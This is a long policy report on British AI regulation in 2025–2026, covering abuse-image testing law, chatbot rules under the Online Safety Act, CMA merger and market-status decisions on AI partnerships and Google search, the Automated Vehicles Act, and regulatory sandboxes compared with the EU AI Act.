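Directly testing whether a model can produce child abuse images creates one if the test succeeds, so developers have had to leave this most direct check out of ordinary safety testing. The new offence would have made the problem worse, because a charity or company studying a model altered to make such images would have been committing a crime by possessing it.

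The 2026 Act provides a "Technology Testing Defence". Ministers can authorise organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do in order to prevent future crime. When ministers proposed the defence in November 2025, they mentioned AI developers and child protection charities as possible testers. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. The testing defence protects only authorised organisations, so an independent researcher who finds a dangerous model by chance could still be at risk of prosecution. It also does not require testing, so a developer can still release an image model that nobody has checked.

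The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, is the main source of figures on the problem. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government describes this as an increase of 26,385%, which means the IWF had found only 13 the year before. The rise is alarming, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was tiny. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category. Across 2024 and 2025, they assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos.

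These counts cover files that analysts have found and judged criminal under British law. They can't measure how much material exists, particularly in private groups or on people's own computers, and they can rise because analysts search harder. The IWF's larger total, 311,610 confirmed reports in 2025, counts reports rather than files, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. A report usually refers to a web page, which may hold one image or thousands. As AI videos become more realistic, analysts may also mistake some for recordings of real abuse.

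### Bringing other chatbots under the Act

On 16 February 2026, the government promised to close the chatbot gap, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It added a power to the Crime and Policing Bill instead of writing the duties into it. The power would let the technology secretary make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The regulations could require companies to reduce the risk of illegal AI content and of people using their chatbots to commit priority offences.

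Baroness Kidron, who had led the Lords' fight over copyright, told peers that the power was very broad but had little substance. She said it did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A chatbot that coached a 13-year-old in extreme dieting might do nothing illegal, so regulations under this power would not necessarily stop it. She also said a family would have nowhere to turn, since Ofcom has no duty to resolve individual complaints and the police have no human perpetrator to pursue.

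On 18 March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred regulation to prosecution, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, and the new crime does not appear in its summary of the final Act. Ministers can also protect children through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which lets them restrict children's access to online services or particular features. They consulted that spring on age and time limits for chatbots.

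Ministers have had the power to regulate AI services since April, but do not appear to have used it by early December. Woodhouse's October briefing still described the Online Safety Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. A one-to-one chatbot that was outside the Act when the Grok scandal began therefore still seems to be outside it.

### Speech, privacy and companies abroad

Critics of the Act, including American officials, say it threatens free speech. Ofcom replies that it is not a censor, because it judges systems and leaves decisions about individual posts to the platforms. That is true, but a platform facing a fine of 10% of its revenue may remove lawful posts to be safe. The free speech objection is weak for sexual images of people who have not consented. It is stronger for chatbot conversations about subjects such as drugs or terrorism, where a cautious company might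 make its chatbot refuse legitimate questions.

Some critics are more worried about how ministers would extend the Act than about their aim. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* notes that ministers could amend any of the Act's provisions in relation to illegal AI content. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons thought that chatbots would need tailored rules, and that these would complicate a law that was already too prescriptive. Ministers can reply that a fixed definition of a chatbot would soon be out of date, but they could still have written the basic duties into the Act.

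Age checks raise a privacy problem because adults have to prove their age too. Paige Collings and Jillian York, writing in Techdirt in July 2026, argued that no reliable method protects everyone's privacy. Companies can choose between methods, and data protection law limits what they do with the information, but neither helps users much if a company loses their data. Applying the illegal content duties to private chats could also reduce privacy if companies complied by monitoring conversations. They could avoid much of that monitoring by making the model refuse requests for illegal content.

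Enforcement abroad is the most practical difficulty, and Ofcom accepts much of the criticism. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), said it was particularly hard to collect fines from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can't get a site blocked just for refusing to pay if the site has since complied or shut out British users, even though its owner could easily let them back in. Griffiths suggested letting courts block sites for unpaid fines or before a likely return, and making urgent temporary orders easier to get.

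These changes would help against small nudification sites that move from one address to another. But neither fines nor blocking orders would stop someone from running an altered open-weight model on a home computer. Only the criminal law applies there, and to enforce it the police must first find the computer.

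## Competition scrutiny of foundation models and AI partnerships

Ofcom can act against a company that offers a harmful chatbot, but competition among AI developers is a matter for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces merger and competition law. The CMA began a review of foundation models in May 2023, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* (2024), two months after the white paper came out. Officials worried that a few large technology companies controlled most of what developers need and could decide which rivals got it.

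### Chips, data, talent and customers

To train a foundation model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Nvidia supplies most of these chips, and many developers rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google also has an advantage in data, because its search crawler copies pages from publishers who depend on appearing in its search results. Few researchers have ever trained a frontier model, and the largest companies can pay them the most. Those companies also own products that people already use, so Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to Word and Windows, while a start-up has to win over each customer separately.

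A company can use its strength in one of these areas to protect itself in another. A start-up with a better writing assistant than Copilot might rent its chips from Microsoft, sell through Microsoft's cloud marketplace and need its product to work inside Word. Microsoft could then hurt the start-up just by being a slow or expensive supplier.

In September 2023 the CMA proposed seven principles for the market, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*. *CMA produces update to paper on foundational AI models* (2024) lists the six in the final version of April 2024: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. "Access" means that developers can get the chips and data they need. Companies have no legal duty to follow these principles.

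The April update also mapped an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*. The count gives small and large investments equal weight, so it is better evidence of how often these six companies are involved than of how much they control. The CMA was considering whether the companies could use partnerships to reinforce or extend their existing market power, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*. It would have to use merger law to stop them from doing so.

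### When a partnership counts as a merger

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, one company can "merge" with another without buying it. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without being able to decide it. The higher levels are de facto control (the ability to decide that policy in practice) and full legal control. Moving from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

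The law sets no minimum shareholding for material influence. The CMA considers whether votes, board seats and commercial ties make one company dependent on the other. A cloud provider could therefore have material influence over a developer that can't get its computing power anywhere else.

The deal must also be big enough. When the CMA reviewed most of the AI partnerships, either the target needed a UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together needed to account for at least 25% of the UK supply of a product or service. The CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal is completed and made public. It can block or change a deal only if the deal passes these tests and is likely to reduce competition substantially.

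| Deal | Decision | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger | Microsoft's €15 million would buy less than 1% of Mistral and gave it no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but allowed | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not a merger the CMA could review | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
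| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

The Inflection case probably set the most useful precedent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the start-up's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so a company can't avoid merger law just by hiring a competitor's employees. It allowed the deal because very few people in Britain used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and other developers competed more strongly with Microsoft's models than Inflection did.

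The CMA reached the same result in its two Anthropic decisions, but for different reasons. It found that Google's non-voting shares and its cloud and distribution agreements did not give Google material influence over Anthropic. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had gained such influence through its $4 billion investment, because that deal failed the size tests. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a British market and £350 million of British turnover, and the other has some link to the country. Amazon's investment might now meet that test.

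### Fifteen months on Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 without telling Microsoft in advance. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, Microsoft said it would hire them all, and by 21 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the board. The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

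The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reported good evidence that Microsoft might control OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing, and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it. It later described five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers over OpenAI, but the published decision omits the details as commercially confidential.

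The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI decided which models to develop. In January 2025 Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI build new computing capacity with other companies, including through the $100 billion Stargate project in the United States, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal.

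Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA could no longer review a merger that old. The CMA had not investigated at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. So it never decided whether the partnership, perhaps the most important in AI, harmed competition. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

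The investigation may have had some effect anyway. During it, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 and its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in January 2025. But regulators elsewhere were also examining the partnership, and OpenAI's growing need for computing is a simpler explanation for the end of exclusivity.

### Powers over companies with strategic market status

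The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA act without a merger or proof that a company has broken the law. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as search, if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. Only very large companies qualify. The CMA has nine months to decide, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* (2026), and can then impose "conduct requirements", which are rules written for that company. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

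The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above Google's search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It does not cover Google's separate Gemini assistant. The CMA had made three designations by September 2026, one in search and two in mobile platforms. None was for foundation models, so the Act has so far affected AI through the products that distribute it.

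### What publishers gained from Google

Google's summaries use text that its crawler collected for search. A reader who finds the answer in the summary has less reason to visit the newspaper that reported it. Publishers told the CMA that they had too little choice over this use of their work, and on 3 June 2026 it imposed a conduct requirement. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains which of their requests it granted:

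| What publishers asked for | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| To keep their work out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results | Yes |
| To choose page by page | Yes, but Google has nine months to build the controls |
| To stop Google using their work to train or fine-tune its models | Yes, but Google need not remove work already in a model |
| Clear links to their work, and data on how readers use it | Yes |
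| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | No, because more controls could confuse publishers |
| Separate crawlers for search and AI | No, because good controls would work as well and be more proportionate |
| Fair payment terms | Not yet, though the CMA may return to this |

Page-level choice is useful to a local newspaper that wants its opening hours and event listings in the summaries but not its investigations. The paper may still hesitate to withdraw anything, because Google can summarise another paper's report of the same story and send readers there. Some publishers also said the summaries were too prominent to leave. The CMA replied that the requirement would improve their bargaining position, and promised to monitor whether they received fair payment.

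Most of the duties became binding only on 3 December 2026 and will last until 10 October 2030, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). It is therefore too early to know how many publishers will opt out or whether Google will pay more of them. The requirement protects foreign publishers too, but only for answers shown to users in Britain. Google's plan to offer the controls worldwide anyway, reported in Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026), is a rare case of British AI rules changing a product everywhere.

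The requirement does not change copyright law, and it applies only to Google. A British newspaper now has a clearer way to refuse Google's AI than OpenAI's, and Google complained that the requirement could restrict it more than its rivals. The CMA answered that it was addressing Google's power in search, which those rivals do not have.

Two further measures could help those rivals. Since June, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) has required Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. In September, the CMA (2026) proposed that people with Android phones or the Chrome browser be able to choose an AI assistant as their default search service, with a yearly reminder. It expected to decide by the end of 2026.

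Microsoft may be the next company the CMA designates, for its business software. The CMA proposed this in October, citing barriers to switching, and was examining how Microsoft bundles products and whether Copilot's rivals can compete (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). A final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Requirements on Microsoft could address one of the main worries about its partnership with OpenAI, that Microsoft would use its position in office software to favour its own AI products.

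### Did pressure for growth change the decisions?

On 21 January 2025 Jonathan Reynolds, who was business secretary then and is again now, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because ministers did not think he was focused enough on growth. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, became interim chair. In May 2025 the government issued a "strategic steer", a non-binding statement of priorities, telling the CMA to put growth and investment first. This went further than the general growth duty on regulators.

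Six weeks after Bokkerink left, the CMA ended its 15-month investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who called the decision a sign that Big Tech had convinced Starmer to "defang our competition regulator". Critics also noticed that the CMA had formally launched its merger inquiry only the day before, but that was a procedural step at the end of the investigation and is poor evidence of a rushed decision.

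The merger decisions as a whole only weakly support Curling's charge. The CMA had already let the other four deals through under Bokkerink, and its staff rather than its chair decide mergers at this stage. Microsoft had also just given up some of its exclusive rights, which weakened the case that it controlled OpenAI. Political pressure may still have affected how officials judged a close case, but nothing in the published reasoning shows it.

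In July 2025 an independent inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritise this, and accepted promises from both companies to make it easier for customers to switch provider or use several at once. The government's steer was among the factors in the decision, according to Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA's approach*. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) called the decision a surprise and asked whether the CMA was under-using its new powers. By October the CMA itself thought more could be done to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

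Pressure for growth seems to have made the CMA more willing to accept promises instead of binding rules, but it still regulated Google and proposed to designate Microsoft.

### Too lenient, or good for competition?

Microsoft said that its partnership with OpenAI promotes competition and innovation, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Training a frontier model costs far more than a start-up can usually raise from ordinary investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have grown so quickly without money and chips from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The CMA now names ChatGPT as one of the services changing how people search, so Microsoft's money helped create one of the few serious challengers to Google.

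Critics can accept all of this and still think the CMA was too lenient, because a developer might have raised the same money without giving its investor exclusive rights over its computing or technology. The CMA examined the effect on competition in only one of the five cases, Inflection. In the others, it went no further than the question of jurisdiction. Much of the leniency therefore came from the law and from the CMA's failure to review OpenAI's deal in 2019, more than from its judgment of the partnerships.

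Later deals support both sides. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and Anthropic took investments from Microsoft and Nvidia and promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Neither developer now depends on a single backer, which makes control by any one company less likely. But the same few companies supply and finance both developers, and merger law, under which regulators review one deal at a time, is badly suited to judging their combined influence.

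Ministers may narrow the scope of merger control further. In March 2025 they promised to consult on making the tests for material influence and share of supply more predictable. Investors would welcome clearer tests, but if the tests required a minimum shareholding, a cloud company could gain influence over a developer through computing contracts without review.

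## Sector rules and regulatory sandboxes for vehicles, medicine and finance

Parliament wrote most of the law that British regulators apply to AI, including merger law, for other purposes, but it passed a law specifically for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, sets a safety standard, requires approval before use and makes a named company answerable for how each vehicle drives. No British law does any of this for frontier models. In medicine and finance, regulators have kept their older rules and run supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, to test how well those rules fit AI.

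### The standard for self-driving vehicles

Under the Act, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody watching the road. This depends on where and when it drives, so an authorisation could cover only motorways. The authorisation must also state whether the vehicle needs a "user-in-charge", someone who sits ready to take over.

The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. No minister can authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved the first statement.

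The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It argued that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. It proposed to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as how well they control their speed, anticipate hazards and deal with cyclists, much as an examiner judges a learner.

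Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, which the Act would allow. The department replied that nobody had defined one, and that exceeding the standard in a planned international regulation would delay the benefits. The argument about definition is a little weak, because participants in the department's own workshops also found "careful and competent" ambiguous.

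The department cited research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, as evidence that the technology can meet the standard. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. The department accepted that these results concern one company and might not apply in Britain. The London Assembly Transport Committee was more sceptical in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), doubting that results from American cities would carry over to London's complicated streets.

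### The company that answers for the vehicle

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is likely to be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must keep the vehicle up to the standard after it goes on sale, and have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle can travel with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

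A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds required information, commits a crime. The manager it nominated as responsible for the information can also be convicted. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the hidden risk leads to a death or serious injury. No British law gives frontier AI developers nearly as strong an incentive to be honest.

The Act also deals with misleading advertising. From 7 January 2027, companies may use the terms "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to British drivers only if the government has authorised or listed it as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because that describes one feature. A wider offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car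 can safely drive itself. This is sensible, since a driver who believes such an advert may stop watching the road.

### A worked example: a motorway crash

Suppose the whole Act is in force, and a woman is answering emails in a car authorised to drive itself on motorways. The car fails to recognise a broken-down van in its lane, hits it and badly injures the van's driver.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a user-in-charge from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself, even where the police might prosecute a human who drove the same way. The user-in-charge has to prove that the system was driving, so they will probably depend on the car's own records. The immunity would not cover someone who was too drunk to take over.

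Government officials can act against the company if a human driving that way would have committed an offence, and they don't have to prove what anyone was thinking. They can order the company to fix the software, compensate the van driver or pay a fine, and can suspend the authorisation for every car of that type. If the company had known that its software missed stationary vehicles and had hidden this from officials, it could be prosecuted for the more serious information offence.

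The van driver can claim compensation from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 without proving that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company. The driver is in a much better position than the rejected job applicant, who first has to find evidence of discrimination.

Small changes in the facts can move the responsibility to someone else:

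| What happened | Who mainly answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car was driving itself where it was authorised to | The authorised company |
| The car asked the woman to take over, and she had not done so when the time ran out | The woman, unless the car also failed to deal safely with her not responding |
| She had tampered with the system so that it would work on an unauthorised road | The woman |
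| The car was a driverless taxi, and the crash was wholly due to its operator breaking the licensing rules | The licensed operator |
| The car was one of the supervised taxis running in London in 2026 | The driver |

Government inspectors can investigate the crash separately, to reduce future risks rather than assign blame. They can demand data, search premises with a warrant and require the police to let them interview a witness first. Their investigations would be a good model for those that ministers want into incidents with AI agents.

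### What had happened by late 2026

Very little of this applies yet. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the statement does not appear to have taken effect by early December. Ministers also have to write regulations on authorisation, operators' licences and data. They expect the full system to be in place from late 2027, according to *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, the government's guidance for emergency services.

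Until then, companies can run driverless pilots if the government lists the vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 Act and, where necessary, exempts it from some vehicle regulations. A company that carries passengers also needs a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which has accepted applications since 15 May 2026. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026).

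For taxi services in London, the agency also needs consent from Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's transport and licenses its taxis. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a transport department official said that a national agency grants the permits to keep safety standards consistent, while local authorities consider the effect on their area. He said there were no plans to change this arrangement. The London Assembly committee wants TfL to grant the permits itself and limit the number of vehicles.

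Uber and the British start-up Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that TfL had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a driver who is responsible for the journey. No company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall, so missing regulations only partly explain the delay.

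The trial was still small and supervised on 1 November, with permission for up to 15 cars, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). In a YouGov survey in June, 42% of Londoners opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. The Assembly committee had heard that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and it found no convincing plan for helping a passenger who was ill or under attack.

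### Was it the first AI statute?

The 2018 Act has a better claim to be Britain's first AI-specific statute than the 2024 Act, which is sometimes described that way. The 2018 Act already let the transport secretary list vehicles as automated (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026), and it created the insurance rule that would help the injured van driver. But it set no safety standard comparable to the 2024 Act's and made no company responsible for how a car drives. Neither Act is strictly AI-specific, since both define the vehicles by what they can do, whatever technology they use.

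The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 can be described as the first British law to regulate the safety of one use of AI from approval to accident investigation. It shows that Parliament can write such a law without defining AI. Cars are easier to regulate than frontier models, though, because everyone can recognise a crash and a car's driving can be compared with a human's. The Act also shows the risk of relying on secondary legislation, since ministers still could not authorise any vehicles under it two and a half years after it passed.

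### How a regulatory sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one of the first regulatory sandboxes in 2016, and many regulators have copied it. A company applies with a product it wants to test, and the FCA checks whether the product is new, could benefit consumers, needs the regulator's help and is ready for a trial.

A successful applicant gets a case officer and agrees a plan with the FCA. The plan sets out how long the test will last, how many customers can take part, how the company will measure the results and what it will do if customers lose money. A company that isn't yet authorised can get a restricted licence for the trial. The FCA can also explain how its rules apply, or waive one of its own rules if the law permits, but it can't suspend an Act of Parliament.

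At the end of the trial, the company reports its results and leaves the sandbox. It may then apply for a full licence, change the product or abandon it. Finishing a trial does not certify that a product is safe, although a company may be tempted to suggest in its marketing that it does.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024. It needed one because the rules on medical devices are written for fairly stable products, such as scanners. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and a language model can answer the same question in different ways.

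The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot, including a Philips system that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and another that answered clinicians' questions from official guidelines. A second phase with seven technologies ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) lists Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath among the participants. One of the products in this phase writes clinical notes.

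The Airlock does not relax any rules. The MHRA and the developers test a product against the current ones to see where they work and where they need to change. Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* lists the main problems they have examined:

- **Errors.** A language model may add a finding to a patient's report that no doctor made.
- **Transparency.** Clinicians need to understand a recommendation well enough to know when to reject it.
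- **Monitoring.** A product that worked in testing may do worse in a hospital with different patients.
- **Updates.** The regulator could approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that the developer would not need a new assessment for each one.
- **Changes of purpose.** A tool that only writes notes may later start to suggest diagnoses, which carries much more risk.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) finds overall that AI raises questions that rules designed for traditional medical technology "were not built to answer". So far the Airlock has produced reports, case studies and recommendations, but no new rules. In June 2025 the MHRA tightened its requirements for monitoring medical devices, but Parliament had approved the changes before the pilot reported, and they apply to devices of every kind.

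The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the government launched on 26 September 2025, took on part of the job of turning the findings into rules. It brings together clinicians, regulators and AI experts to advise the MHRA on a new framework, and it asked the public for evidence that winter. The MHRA had planned to publish the framework in 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

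Current British rules put many software products in the lowest risk class of medical device, so their manufacturers can declare for themselves that the products comply. This weakness is more basic than any specific to AI. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes, which require an outside assessment. That change would probably do more for patients than another round of trials, because it would apply to every company's products, not just the dozen or so in the Airlock.

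### Trials in finance and the charge of waiting for harm

The FCA now offers two kinds of help with AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in October 2025, gives companies at an early stage computing power from Nvidia and data to experiment with. AI Live Testing is for companies ready to use a system with real customers. The first group to join it included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Participants can discuss with the FCA and its technical adviser how to test a model, what to monitor and when a human should step in. They still have to follow all the usual rules.

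In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. More than three-quarters of British financial companies were already using AI, including for insurance claims and credit decisions. The committee worried about unexplained refusals, fraud, and many companies depending on the same few American suppliers.

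It made three main recommendations. The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how senior managers must supervise it. The regulators should stress-test AI, for example to see what would happen if many trading systems reacted to a shock in the same way. The Treasury should use its powers over "critical third parties", the suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those powers had existed for a year, but the Treasury had not yet applied them to any AI or cloud company.

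The Bank replied that it had taken steps to assess the risks from AI and strengthen the financial system, and would consider the recommendations. The FCA welcomed the committee's interest. It had argued before that AI changes too fast for special rules, and that its existing rules already require companies to treat customers well and hold named executives responsible. A week after the committee's report, the FCA announced a review of the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executives.

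The FCA has a good case against a separate AI rulebook, but the committee had mostly asked for something else. A bank executive who is personally responsible for a lending model needs to know what counts as reasonable supervision, and the FCA could explain that without making a new rule. Live testing helps the companies that take part, but the rest have to wait for the FCA to publish what it learned. A trial inside one bank also can't show what happens when 20 banks use the same model, so stress tests would add something the sandboxes can't.

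### The AI Growth Lab

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, proposed a more ambitious sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025. It would let companies test AI products with particular legal requirements suspended for a limited time. The government suggested starting with healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing. It asked whether ministers should run the lab centrally or leave each trial to the relevant sector's regulator.

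The Regulating for Growth Bill would provide the lab's legal basis by letting ministers relax a rule through secondary legislation, first for a trial and then permanently. Until Parliament passes the bill, the lab can suspend only those statutory rules that ministers already have the power to relax. No trial appears to have started by early December 2026.

The government promised that trials would not affect consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property. Officials would supervise each trial and could stop it, and companies that broke the conditions could be fined.

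Many of the rules that companies find most restrictive exist to protect someone, so the lab's usefulness will depend on how strictly ministers interpret these limits. Suppose a rule requires a qualified person to interpret every X-ray, and a company wants its software to clear the normal ones by itself. The rule protects patients, so a strict reading of the safety limit would exclude the trial. A looser reading would allow it if the software seemed at least as accurate as a radiologist, but the trial is meant to establish whether it is.

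Critics of such powers also object to letting ministers change Acts with little parliamentary scrutiny. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, objected that uncertainty, cost, data and skills did more than regulation to hold law firms back from using AI. If that is true elsewhere too, suspending rules will achieve little, and clear guidance would be cheaper. The patients, tenants or defendants affected by a trial may also not know that it is happening, in which case they cannot consent to it.

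The case for the lab is that some old rules require a human signature or a paper form for reasons that no longer matter, and a trial is a safer way to identify those rules than repeal. The lab would be easier to defend if an independent evaluator assessed each trial and Parliament had to vote again before any change became permanent.

### What the evidence on sandboxes can show

The best evidence on British sandboxes concerns fundraising. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the FCA's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable companies that did not enter. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%, probably in part because investors trust a company more if a regulator has examined it.

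This suggests that sandboxes help young companies to grow, but it doesn't show that their products are safer. The FCA chooses promising applicants, who might have done better anyway, and the researchers could correct for only some of the differences. More investment also doesn't show that customers are better off. Measuring safety would require following the customers of similar companies inside and outside the sandbox for years and counting complaints, losses and injuries.

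Sandboxes are better at finding problems in rules than at proving that products are safe. Regulators can discover that a requirement makes no sense for a language model after working with one developer in the Airlock, but a dozen volunteers can't show how often AI devices harm patients. It is also too early to say whether the Airlock has got good products to patients faster.

The London taxi trial has the same limitation. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven. If each of the 15 cars covered 50,000 miles in a year, together they would drive 750,000 miles, so a year without a death would be almost no evidence that they were safer than human drivers. The trial can still show whether the cars block ambulances, confuse cyclists or stop in the middle of junctions, provided that TfL records how often the human driver had to take over.

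## British and European results compared

British sandboxes are hard to judge partly because nobody tracks the customers of similar companies outside them. The British system as a whole has a better comparison in the European Union, which has similar economies and nearly the same data protection law but has also had a general AI law, the AI Act, since August 2024. The comparison is still rough, because much of the Act did not yet apply by December 2026.

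### How much of the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or judging who can repay a loan. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for the most capable models.

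In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the extra time is for finishing technical standards and guidelines and setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives most of the new dates:

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
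|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Little tested |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | Enforceable since August 2026; information requests but no known fines |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Little tested |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content from older systems | 2 December 2026 | Days old |
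| Bans on tools for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Days old |
| High-risk uses, such as job screening | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

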